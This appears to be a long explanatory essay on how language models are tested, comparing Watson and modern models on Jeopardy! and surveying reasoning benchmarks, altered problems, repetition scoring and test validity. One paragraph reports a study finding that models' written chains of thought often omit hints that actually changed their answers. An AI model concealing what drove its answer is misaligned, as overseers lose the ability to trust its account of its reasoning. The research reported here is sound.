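Oran Looney's blog post *Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs* (2024) used a larger sample. He gave each model 2,000 clues from an archive of more than 200,000, leaving out those that linked to pictures or sound. The prompt contained the category, the clue and one solved example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then graded each response against the reference answer. Looney calls the test "a half-baked benchmark", but its samples are large enough to tell most of the models apart.

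In a preprint, Noever and McKee tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model in a 9-gigabyte file, on all 529,939 clues in an archive of 41 seasons. The model had to answer every clue, and a program accepted answers whose words matched the reference exactly or nearly. They also gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, a random sample of 300 clues. The Watson row in the table below shows results from a blind test run by Watson's makers, in which the system answered everything.

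| System | Tester | Clues | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Brown and colleagues | 3,508 | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Looney | 2,000 | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Looney | 2,000 | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Looney | 2,000 | 89.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Looney | 2,000 | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | Looney | 2,000 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Looney | 2,000 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Noever and McKee | 529,939 | 67.0% |
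| Claude Opus 4.8 | Noever and McKee | 300 | 96% |

In the same year, GPT-4o answered 96 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly and 38 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Both tests ask for short factual answers, and the gap comes largely from how the questions were chosen. *Jeopardy!* writers want contestants to have a fair chance, whereas OpenAI wanted questions that its models got wrong, so neither score measures the share of all facts that GPT-4o can recall.

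The clues that are hard for language models only partly overlap with those that are hard for people. Qwen2.5-14B answered 71 per cent of the low-value clues correctly and 64 per cent of the high-value ones, a small drop given that the show assigns higher values to harder clues. It scored 88 per cent on science but only 58 per cent on wordplay and 48 per cent on Final Jeopardy clues. Noever and McKee infer that any model trained to follow instructions can now interpret oddly phrased clues, a task that took up much of IBM's engineering. Handling the letters and sounds of words is still a weakness, at least in a model of this size.

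### Why the scores do not line up

A model may have seen the old clues in its training data. Noever and McKee checked this for Qwen2.5-14B with 8,950 clues from 2025 onwards, which aired after its training ended. Its accuracy was 65 per cent, only two points lower than on the whole archive, so memorised clues probably account for little of its score. They found a similar result for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 95 per cent on the newer clues, but this is much weaker evidence because Claude is a much later model and could have seen those clues in training. Each of its samples also had only 300 clues, so the one-point difference between its scores is well within chance.

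They also claim that Watson would score zero on any clue written after it was built. They did not test this, and it is almost certainly false. Watson answered most clues correctly in its blind test, and all of those clues were new to it. A 2025 clue about the Sistine Chapel ceiling, for example, requires no knowledge that was unavailable in 2011. Watson would have failed mainly on clues about events after 2011.

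The systems also drew on different text. Watson used less than one terabyte of data to find and weigh answers, according to an IBM description that Thompson quotes, and IBM had chosen its sources with *Jeopardy!* in mind. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), which Noever and McKee estimate at 70 terabytes. Some of the language models' advantage may therefore come from training on more text. But Watson could consult its text during play, while Qwen2.5-14B had to answer from a file about 8,000 times smaller than its training text.

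The grading method can change a score by several points. One *Jeopardy!* clue describes the young riverboat apprentice who wrote an article that grew into *Life on the Mississippi*. The reference answer in a dataset built from the show is Mark Twain, so strict matching rejects "Samuel Clemens", the name he used at the time. Human judges are more flexible. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger describe a contestant who answered "endoscope" when the show wanted a more specific instrument, and a panel ruled his answer correct. They also examined two systems whose scores on SQuAD, the reading test, differed by almost four points. Of 100 questions that only the higher-scoring system was marked right on, about two-thirds showed no real difference, usually because the two answers were essentially the same.

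Using a language model as judge avoids the Mark Twain problem but introduces others. When two of Looney's contestants answered "What is a gun?" for a Winchester rifle, GPT-4 Turbo accepted one and rejected the other. Looney estimates that about 1 per cent of rulings were wrong, but did not measure this. GPT-4 Turbo also graded its own answers, so its 0.35-point lead over GPT-4o means very little. Noever and McKee expect a judge of this kind to raise Qwen2.5-14B's score by 3 to 5 per cent. The model scored 71.5 per cent with such a judge on a balanced sample of 1,384 clues, almost exactly Watson's blind-test figure.

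None of these tests used a buzzer, whereas on *Jeopardy!* a player who presses too early is locked out for a fraction of a second. Qwen2.5-14B typically answered in 0.83 seconds, compared with about three seconds for Watson, so its answering speed would not have kept it from competing.

Waldoch tries to remove the buzzer's effect from the 2011 match by counting only the clues each player answered. Watson got 66 right and 8 wrong (89 per cent), Jennings 26 right and 4 wrong (87 per cent), and Rutter 22 right and 3 wrong (88 per cent, although Waldoch gives 92). By this measure Watson was about as accurate as the two champions, and it won by a large dollar margin because it answered far more often.

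### Forced answers and chosen answers

Whether Watson or a language model ranks higher can depend on whether Watson must answer every clue. O'Leary calculated that Watson was right on 75.4 per cent of all the contest clues, and on 94.1 per cent of those it was confident enough to attempt. The second figure is higher than Waldoch's 89 per cent, presumably because it includes clues that Watson was ready to answer when a human pressed first. Llama 3 70B was right on 89.5 per cent of all the clues, which is 14 points above Watson's score on the full set but nearly 5 points below its score when it may skip clues it is unsure of.

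Suppose each system faces 100 clues at these rates, and Watson attempts 70 when it can choose. A right answer earns one point. The last two columns show the total when a wrong answer loses one point, as on *Jeopardy!*, and when it loses five.

| System | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Error costs 1 | Error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, answers all | 89.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 79.0 | 37.0 |
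| Watson, answers all | 75.4 | 24.6 | 0 | 50.8 | −47.6 |
| Watson, answers 70 | 65.9 | 4.1 | 30 | 61.7 | 45.2 |

Llama 3 70B outscores Watson under Jeopardy!'s own rules, but Watson moves ahead once the penalty for an error is about 3.7 times the reward for a right answer, as it might be in medicine or law. This comparison is slightly unfair to Llama 3 70B, which could also skip clues if someone set a confidence threshold for it. A proper comparison would need both systems' precision curves on the same clues.

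*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge when to answer, in live matches between experienced quiz teams and three models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Each of the 243 questions was a series of clues that went from hard to easy, and either side could interrupt at any point. In the paper's example, a right answer earned ten points and a wrong early one lost five. Reaction time gave the models no advantage, because the researchers had worked out beforehand when each would buzz.

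The best quarter of the 17 human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model. Knowledge alone does not explain the difference, because for most of each question GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to have the right answer than all but the strongest human players. But they often did not buzz when they had it, and GPT-4 in particular buzzed too readily with wrong answers. In a separate survey, people who had the right answer buzzed more than half the time on most questions, and the models less than 45 per cent of the time. One player said that the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

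Models gave some wrong answers that no informed person would give. When the correct answer was the treatise *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". Watson had scorers for answer type to catch mistakes like these.

The matches put the machines at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the question writers could see an older model's guesses as they worked and rewrote clues that it got right too early. The systems that competed are also old by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a system can be more accurate than Watson without being better at judging when to answer.

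Live matches are expensive, and *Quizbowl* (2019) describes a cheaper substitute. Researchers record when each human player buzzed and what they answered, then replay the records against a machine to see which would have buzzed first. If the machine interrupts with a wrong answer, the records don't show what the human would have said after hearing the rest of the question, so researchers assume the human would have been right. The average player in these records buzzed after 65 per cent of the question and was right 60 per cent of the time.

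### How much the quiz can show

Jennings has tried chatbots on *Jeopardy!* clues and told Fox News that current models "would clean Watson's clock". On accuracy, the evidence supports him. Watson made 29 errors in every 100 clues, and the best models, which score 96 per cent, make about a seventh as many. Those scores may be a few points too high because of old clues and lenient grading, but even then the models make far fewer errors than Watson. They also reach this level without Watson's 25,000 training clues. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 89.6 per cent after seeing one example in its prompt. When Looney trained it further on 1,000 clues, the score rose to 92.8 per cent, and 10,000 clues gave no additional benefit. He concludes that the training taught it how to play rather than new facts.

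Watson answered 71.1 per cent of the quiz clues correctly, so a later system can beat it by at most 28.9 percentage points. That gain would measure progress only in answering trivia, since a language model with no other ability could still answer every clue correctly.

The systems differ more in what else they can do. IBM spent five years trying to turn Watson into a tutor, an effort that LA School Report describes as essentially a dead end. Looney's test, by contrast, used GPT-4 Turbo both to answer clues and to judge another model's responses. As the judge, it read the clue, the reference answer and the response, decided whether the response was good enough, and often explained its ruling. Looney switched it from one job to the other by writing a new paragraph of instructions.

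## How is reasoning in language models tested?

A quiz clue mostly tests what a system can recall. Reasoning means working out an answer from the information given, and it is harder to test because a right answer doesn't show how the system got there. In one question from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, a ball dropped from rest accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s². The test-taker has to choose the ball's acceleration just after it is thrown downward instead, assuming no air resistance. The options are 9.8 m/s², more than that, less than that, and "cannot say" without the speed of the throw.

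Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for a ball's acceleration after it leaves the hand. A model could infer the answer, 9.8 m/s², from the fact that only gravity then acts on the ball. It could also recall the answer if its training data contained the question, or rely on a surface pattern, such as a tendency for the right option to repeat a number from the question. All three methods produce the same letter, so the score doesn't show which one the model used.

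In practice, recall and inference blend together. A student who has solved twenty problems about falling balls recalls the method for the next one and works out only the details. Testing how far a problem can differ from the training data before a model fails is therefore more useful than asking whether the model "really" reasons.

Most current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps are useful evidence of how a model reasons, but they may leave out what actually produced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Most researchers instead test reasoning by varying the questions.

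### Examinations of knowledge and reasoning

Hendrycks and colleagues compiled MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020 from freely available questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25 per cent. A simple correction removes the lucky guesses:

share known = (score − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

Corrected for guessing, GPT-3's score of 43.9 per cent on MMLU falls to about 25 per cent. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5 per cent before any such correction, and the researchers estimated that experts would reach about 90 per cent in their own subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models have since passed 90 per cent. MMLU has reached saturation, meaning that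 the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. It was always a weak test of inference, because Hendrycks and colleagues collected questions that were already online and could have appeared in training data.

BIG-bench Hard relies less on knowledge. Suzgun and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from 23 kinds of task on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. One kind gives a chain of claims about honesty and asks whether the last speaker tells the truth. In an invented example, Ana tells the truth, Ben says Ana lies, and Cal says Ben lies. Cal tells the truth, because Ben's claim is false. A program can generate any number of these items, so remembering a particular one helps little. But the last speaker is truthful whenever the word "lies" appears an even number of times, and a model that had learned this rule would score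 perfectly on this task without following who said what.

Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 56.6 per cent on the reasoning benchmark BIG-bench Hard when it answered directly and 73.9 per cent when the prompt showed it how to write out steps first. The average human rater scored 67.7 per cent and the best scored 94.4. The 17-point gain is some evidence against pure recall, since a model that had stored the answers should not need the steps. By mid-2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 93.1 per cent. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers replaced every task with a harder one, and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8 per cent on the new version.

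GPQA is meant to contain questions that people can't answer just by looking things up. In 2023, Rein and colleagues had specialists write its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible energy differences, and the test-taker must choose the difference large enough to tell the states apart. Answering it requires the uncertainty principle and a short calculation. Other specialists in the same field scored 65 per cent. Skilled people from other fields scored 34 per cent, not much better than chance, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. On Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed more closely, OpenAI's o1 scored 78 per cent in 2024, and Google reported 91.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro a year later.

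Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. The tasks include translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions and identifying tiny anatomical structures in birds (SciTechDaily, *Don't Panic Yet*, 2026). Each question must have one verifiable answer that a quick search won't find. An earlier version had 2,700 questions, of which 24 per cent were multiple-choice and 13 per cent required understanding a diagram or figure (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, 2025). The questions cover so many specialities that no one person could provide a human baseline.

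The organisers tried each candidate question on leading models and dropped any that a model answered correctly. Scores therefore started near zero, at 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 8 for o1. Because these scores partly reflect the filter, a model released a little later, with different gaps in its knowledge, would probably score higher even if it were no better overall. This effect can explain a few points of the rise since then but hardly all of it, because Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4 per cent for a version of Gemini 3 in early 2026. The early models were also badly overconfident in their wrong answers, a fault that IBM's engineers had worked to remove from Watson.

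Guessing is almost useless on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024 with unpublished problems written by mathematicians. One of the few public samples asks how many points lie on a certain curve over a number system with 5¹⁸ elements. A program can instantly check the answer, 3,814,708,984,376, but the solver doesn't have to prove it. Such a curve can have at most q + 1 + 6√q points, where q is 5¹⁸, and this one has exactly that many. A solver who only suspects this can therefore calculate the answer and get full marks.

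The best models solved under 2 per cent of FrontierMath's problems when it was released. In 2025 Epoch gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of mathematicians, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved about 19 per cent, slightly less than OpenAI's o4-mini. At the end of that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved about 40 per cent of the problems in the three easier tiers, and models released in 2026 have scored far higher.

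| Exam | Human score | Early model score | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% crowdworkers, about 90% experts (estimate) | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | Over 90% |
| BIG-bench Hard | 67.7% average rater, 94.4% best | 73.9% (Codex with steps, 2022) | 93.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) |
| GPQA | 65% experts, 34% other skilled people | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 91.9% on Diamond (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
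| Humanity's Last Exam | None across all subjects | About 8% (o1, 2025) | 48.4% (Gemini 3, early 2026) |
| FrontierMath | About 19%, average team | Under 2% (2024) | About 40% on easier tiers (GPT-5.2, 2025) |

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, is a problem for all five exams. A newly written exam avoids its most direct form. South Korea sets a new university entrance exam every November, and in 2026 a reporter gave the papers to several AI systems. According to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT also answered every English question correctly, but it got only 32 mathematics questions right and left 12 of the other 14 unconfirmed.

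This was an informal test, and the settings and tools differed between systems. It still makes it unlikely that a perfect score in mathematics came from recalling the exact questions. However, a model may have learned the methods by training on decades of past papers, which students also use to practise for this exam.

### Novel puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be unsolvable by familiar methods. Chollet published the first set in 2019 with his paper on measuring intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, the first grid has green outlines on a black background, and in the second, every area enclosed by an outline is yellow. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles use no words and require no school knowledge,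 only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from this first set, ARC-AGI-1, but computers did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the series, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger helped little, and models that answer without intermediate reasoning still did poorly in 2026.

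Two methods raised scores sharply in 2024. Test-time training, the winning approach in that year's competition, adjusts a model on the examples in each puzzle before it answers, and reached 53.5 per cent. In December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which generated very long chains of thought, scored 75.7 per cent within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. Both methods do substantial computation after the model has seen the puzzle. Their scores are hard to explain by recall of stored answers, because the official test puzzles were private.

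The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complex, so that a solver may need to apply several in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People took longer to solve each task, about 300 seconds on average, and over 400 untrained people took part in tests to confirm that every task was solvable. The best verified score was 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI reported its best result as 95.0 per cent. The 2025 competition limited computing power, and a much smaller system won it with 24 per cent.

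Scores on the benchmark rose from near zero to near the ceiling in sixteen months, which few benchmarks have done. Models may have become far better at inferring new rules, but the foundation suspects that part of the gain came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The private puzzles would still be new, but they would closely resemble some of the training data.

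Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, which is unsurprising for a famous public benchmark. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the ARC Prize Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This evidence doesn't show how many similar puzzles the model had trained on, or how much they raised its score.

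ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced still grids with small games without instructions. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. In one public game, the player steers a block through a maze and has to discover that crossing certain squares changes a symbol, which must match another symbol at the exit. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so the model has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would be less useful.

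The score depends on the number of actions. If a human needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model earns

level score = (h ÷ a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for levels on which it beats the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose the human figure is 10 actions on every level, and a model takes 10 on the first, 20 on the second and 40 on the third, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is about 11 per cent. A model that finished all five levels in twice the human number of actions would score 25 per cent.

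Squaring the ratio penalises blind search. The winning program in a 2025 preview competition was a small network, not a language model. It learned which actions changed the picture and then tried them, relying on chance to win, and it scored 12.58 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games during the same preview and completed most of them.

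An ordinary person who attempted every game in ARC-AGI-3 would probably score well below 100 per cent, despite the claim that humans solve 100 per cent of it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them completed every level. The human figure for each level comes from a middling performer among those who finished it, so it leaves out those who gave up.

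When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the frontier models, at 0.50 per cent. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would have scored 6.7 per cent, so the models were failing almost completely. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in a run that cost about $26,000. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software around a model during a test.

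A score of 62.7 per cent could mean that GPT-6 Astra finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human figure, or that it matched people on some games and failed on others. The average doesn't distinguish between these results, which would have quite different implications for generality. Either way, the score rose sharply within six months on private games. ARC Prize cautions that solving closed games with fixed rules does not prove general intelligence.

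### Altered problems

A small change to a familiar problem should reveal whether a model has memorized it. Wu and colleagues tested models this way in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), using what they call counterfactual tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The procedure is the same except that a column carries at nine rather than ten.

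GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and far less accurate in base nine. It did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are rarely used, as expected if accuracy depends partly on how often similar sums appeared in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in ten other tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from one. They also asked simpler control questions to check that the model's errors did not come from misreading the new rule.

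People also slow down when they do arithmetic in base nine. A drop in a model's performance is suspicious only if it exceeds the drop in people who know the rule and have enough time, and the original study did not measure the drop in people. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell compared people with GPT models on a related task, completing letter patterns in a shuffled alphabet. People coped well, but the GPT models got much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly for reasons other than poor analogical reasoning. When they let GPT-4 run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. The models' drop was therefore due more to a weakness in counting than to a lack of analogical reasoning.

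The best-known altered test is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released in October 2024. They took 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and turned each into a template whose names and numbers a program could change. They made 50 versions from each template, with different answers but the same reasoning.

GPT-4o lost only 0.3 points on average, while some small models lost considerably more. Changing the content of the problems lowered scores further. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the total is 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. On a set of problems with irrelevant details like this, the small model Phi-3-mini lost about 65 points, GPT-4o about 32 and o1-preview 17.5.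 Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate steps from their training data and do not perform genuine logical reasoning.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that much of the variation between versions was what chance would produce. The standard error of a score p on n items is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time on 100 items, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so its scores on two versions of the test could easily differ by four or five points even if they were equally hard. Chance could therefore explain the small drops, but not a loss of 32 points. In the kiwi problem, a solver may reasonably suppose that the writer mentioned the small kiwis for a purpose, because every number in a school problem usually matters. Without people's scores on the same items, nobody can tell how much of the loss reflects bad reasoning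 and how much reflects a sensible guess about what the question meant.

For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues altered 279 hard competition problems in two ways. Simple alterations left the original method valid, while hard ones changed the wording only slightly but made the original method fail. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points on the hard alterations. Some of that drop must come from the new problems being harder for anyone, but Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model applied the old method without checking whether it still worked, which difficulty alone does not explain.

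Researchers can also alter a problem by making it bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and added discs until accuracy fell to zero. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. Lawsen replied that the models had to write out every move and ran into limits on the length of their output. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, they could write one. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models were marked wrong for not solving them. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about inference, though it is fair evidence that 2025 models could not reliably write out every step of a very long procedure.

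Most of the models in these studies are now old, and the size of their drops in score should not be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026. The lesson about method holds up better. A model can score lower on altered questions because it memorised the original answers, but also because the new problem is harder, the question is ambiguous or the reply format causes errors, and a study has to rule out these other causes one by one. The most recent test to use altered versions combines them with repetition.

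### The same simple question, again and again

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. The name is a reversal of Humanity's Last Exam, and the questions are elementary. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs, and the model must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

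In *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), each question had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and surprising for an advanced model to get wrong. At least one of five models from early 2026 also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

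The exam's main contribution is its scoring. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

solved at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

right every time = p^k

If a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then over four attempts it has a 99.99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once and a 66 per cent chance of succeeding every time. The gap between these measures grows with each further attempt. Mathematicians looking for a proof may care only about the first measure, since they can discard the failures, but someone who wants invoices read correctly needs the second.

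Humanity's First Exam extends the stricter measure to whole families of four prompts. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best of the 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, and each solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure with 92.4 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

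These figures also show that GPT-6.2 Astra has a few specific weaknesses and is otherwise very dependable. It answered 97.8 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its mistakes were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4 per cent of the time, so its mistakes must cluster. Over four attempts at every prompt, it would make roughly 48 errors, in only about ten of the 136 families.

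Most of those weaknesses are probably in visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, chiefly misjudged positions and directions (31 per cent) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning improved results much less on these prompts than on text. If a model misreads the colour of a letter, it will still get the wrong answer by reasoning carefully from that colour. The exam is therefore a better test of dependable perception than of reasoning, and its 57 text-only families measure reasoning better than the overall score does.

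People do less well on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. A person who made random slips at this rate would get 16 answers in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. Human errors surely cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but it might well be below the best model's 92.4 per cent. Because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had failed, the exam doesn't measure how often a model fails at simple questions in general.

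### What each design can rule out

It helps to compare how three imaginary systems would do on a reasoning test. The first stores every published question with its answer and can do nothing else. The second has learned the standard method for each common type of problem and always applies the closest one. The third works out every answer from the information given but makes a random mistake 3 per cent of the time.

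| Test | Stored answers | Standard methods | Inference with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published exam | High | High | 97% |
| Newly written exam of a familiar type | Low | High | 97% |
| Puzzles unlike any in training | Low | Low | High |
| Altered problem, old method still valid | Low | High | 97% |
| Altered problem, old method invalid | Low | Low | 97% |
| Sixteen simple answers in a row | Low if the items are private | High on familiar types | 61% |

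Published exams cannot distinguish these systems, because any of them could score highly on MMLU, and on HLE too if its public questions had entered the training data. Scale AI keeps a private set of HLE questions partly for this reason, since a model that had memorised the public ones should do noticeably worse on the private ones. Making questions difficult does not by itself ensure that they test reasoning. A question about an obscure detail of hummingbird bones is hard because few people know the answer, but a model trained on the right monograph does not need to infer it.

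FrontierMath's private problems and the Korean exam both rule out memorized answers fairly well. A model could still solve them with standard methods, but in research-level mathematics that can mean choosing among hundreds of known techniques and combining four of them. Many mathematicians do this for a living, and it seems right to call it reasoning even if each technique was already in a textbook.

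Unlike the other tests, repetition rules out luck. A model that guesses among four options has a 68 per cent chance of being right at least once in four attempts, but only a 0.4 per cent chance of being right on all four. A low strict score doesn't mean that a system can't infer, as the third system's 61 per cent shows, and a system can get a high one using methods learned by rote.

Testers can tell whether a model is inferring an answer or applying a standard method only by using novel puzzles or by altering familiar problems so that the standard method fails. Both approaches require knowing what the model was trained on, which developers seldom disclose. Testers can keep their own puzzles off the internet, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, but they cannot check whether a developer has generated many similar ones for training.

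## What can raise a score without raising ability?

A model's score can rise more than its ability if the model has practiced on similar puzzles, seen the test items, looked up answers during the test or run in a more helpful harness. Each of these weakens construct validity, the match between a test and the ability it should measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

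### What a valid test needs

A test has content validity when its items cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. Many coding benchmarks consist of reported bugs for a coding agent to fix. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with such agents. In the longer sessions, which made up about a third of the total, the engineers also asked questions about the code, made plans, reviewed changes and reorganised existing code. A set of bugs may test bug fixing well, but it has low content validity as a test of software engineering.

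Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), Shibaev and colleagues found that optimising for one coding benchmark improved results on others only to a limited extent. If all the benchmarks measured general coding ability, the gain should have appeared on each.

A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not depend on abilities it isn't meant to measure. A mathematics test lacks it if answers must follow a strict data format, because a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets the same mark as one that can't solve it.

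Criterion validity means that a score agrees with an outcome outside the test that people care about. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined agents' code changes that had passed every human-written test. It estimated that the changes would each need another 26 minutes of work on average before the project could accept them. METR calls this estimate very rough, but the changes clearly still needed work after passing the tests.

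Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well published benchmarks meet these standards. They used keywords and then the model GPT-4o mini to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, of which 29 experts kept 445. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering how the benchmark's makers defined the ability, chose the items, scored the answers and interpreted the results. A second expert answered the same questions for a random sample of 46 papers. Agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

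In one review, about 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took all their items from easily obtained datasets, and another 27 per cent took some. Relying on such datasets can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, problems from a school competition that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger ones. Only 16 per cent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

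Most of these failings make it unclear what a higher score would mean, but don't raise the score itself. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the set of school word problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. They also think contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over time, which is a different kind of problem because it changes the number itself.

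### Contamination

Developers who collect text from the web may pick up a benchmark's own files or a blog post that explains the solutions. They may also add practice questions in later training or deliberately include test items, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). Searching the training data for exact copies misses paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

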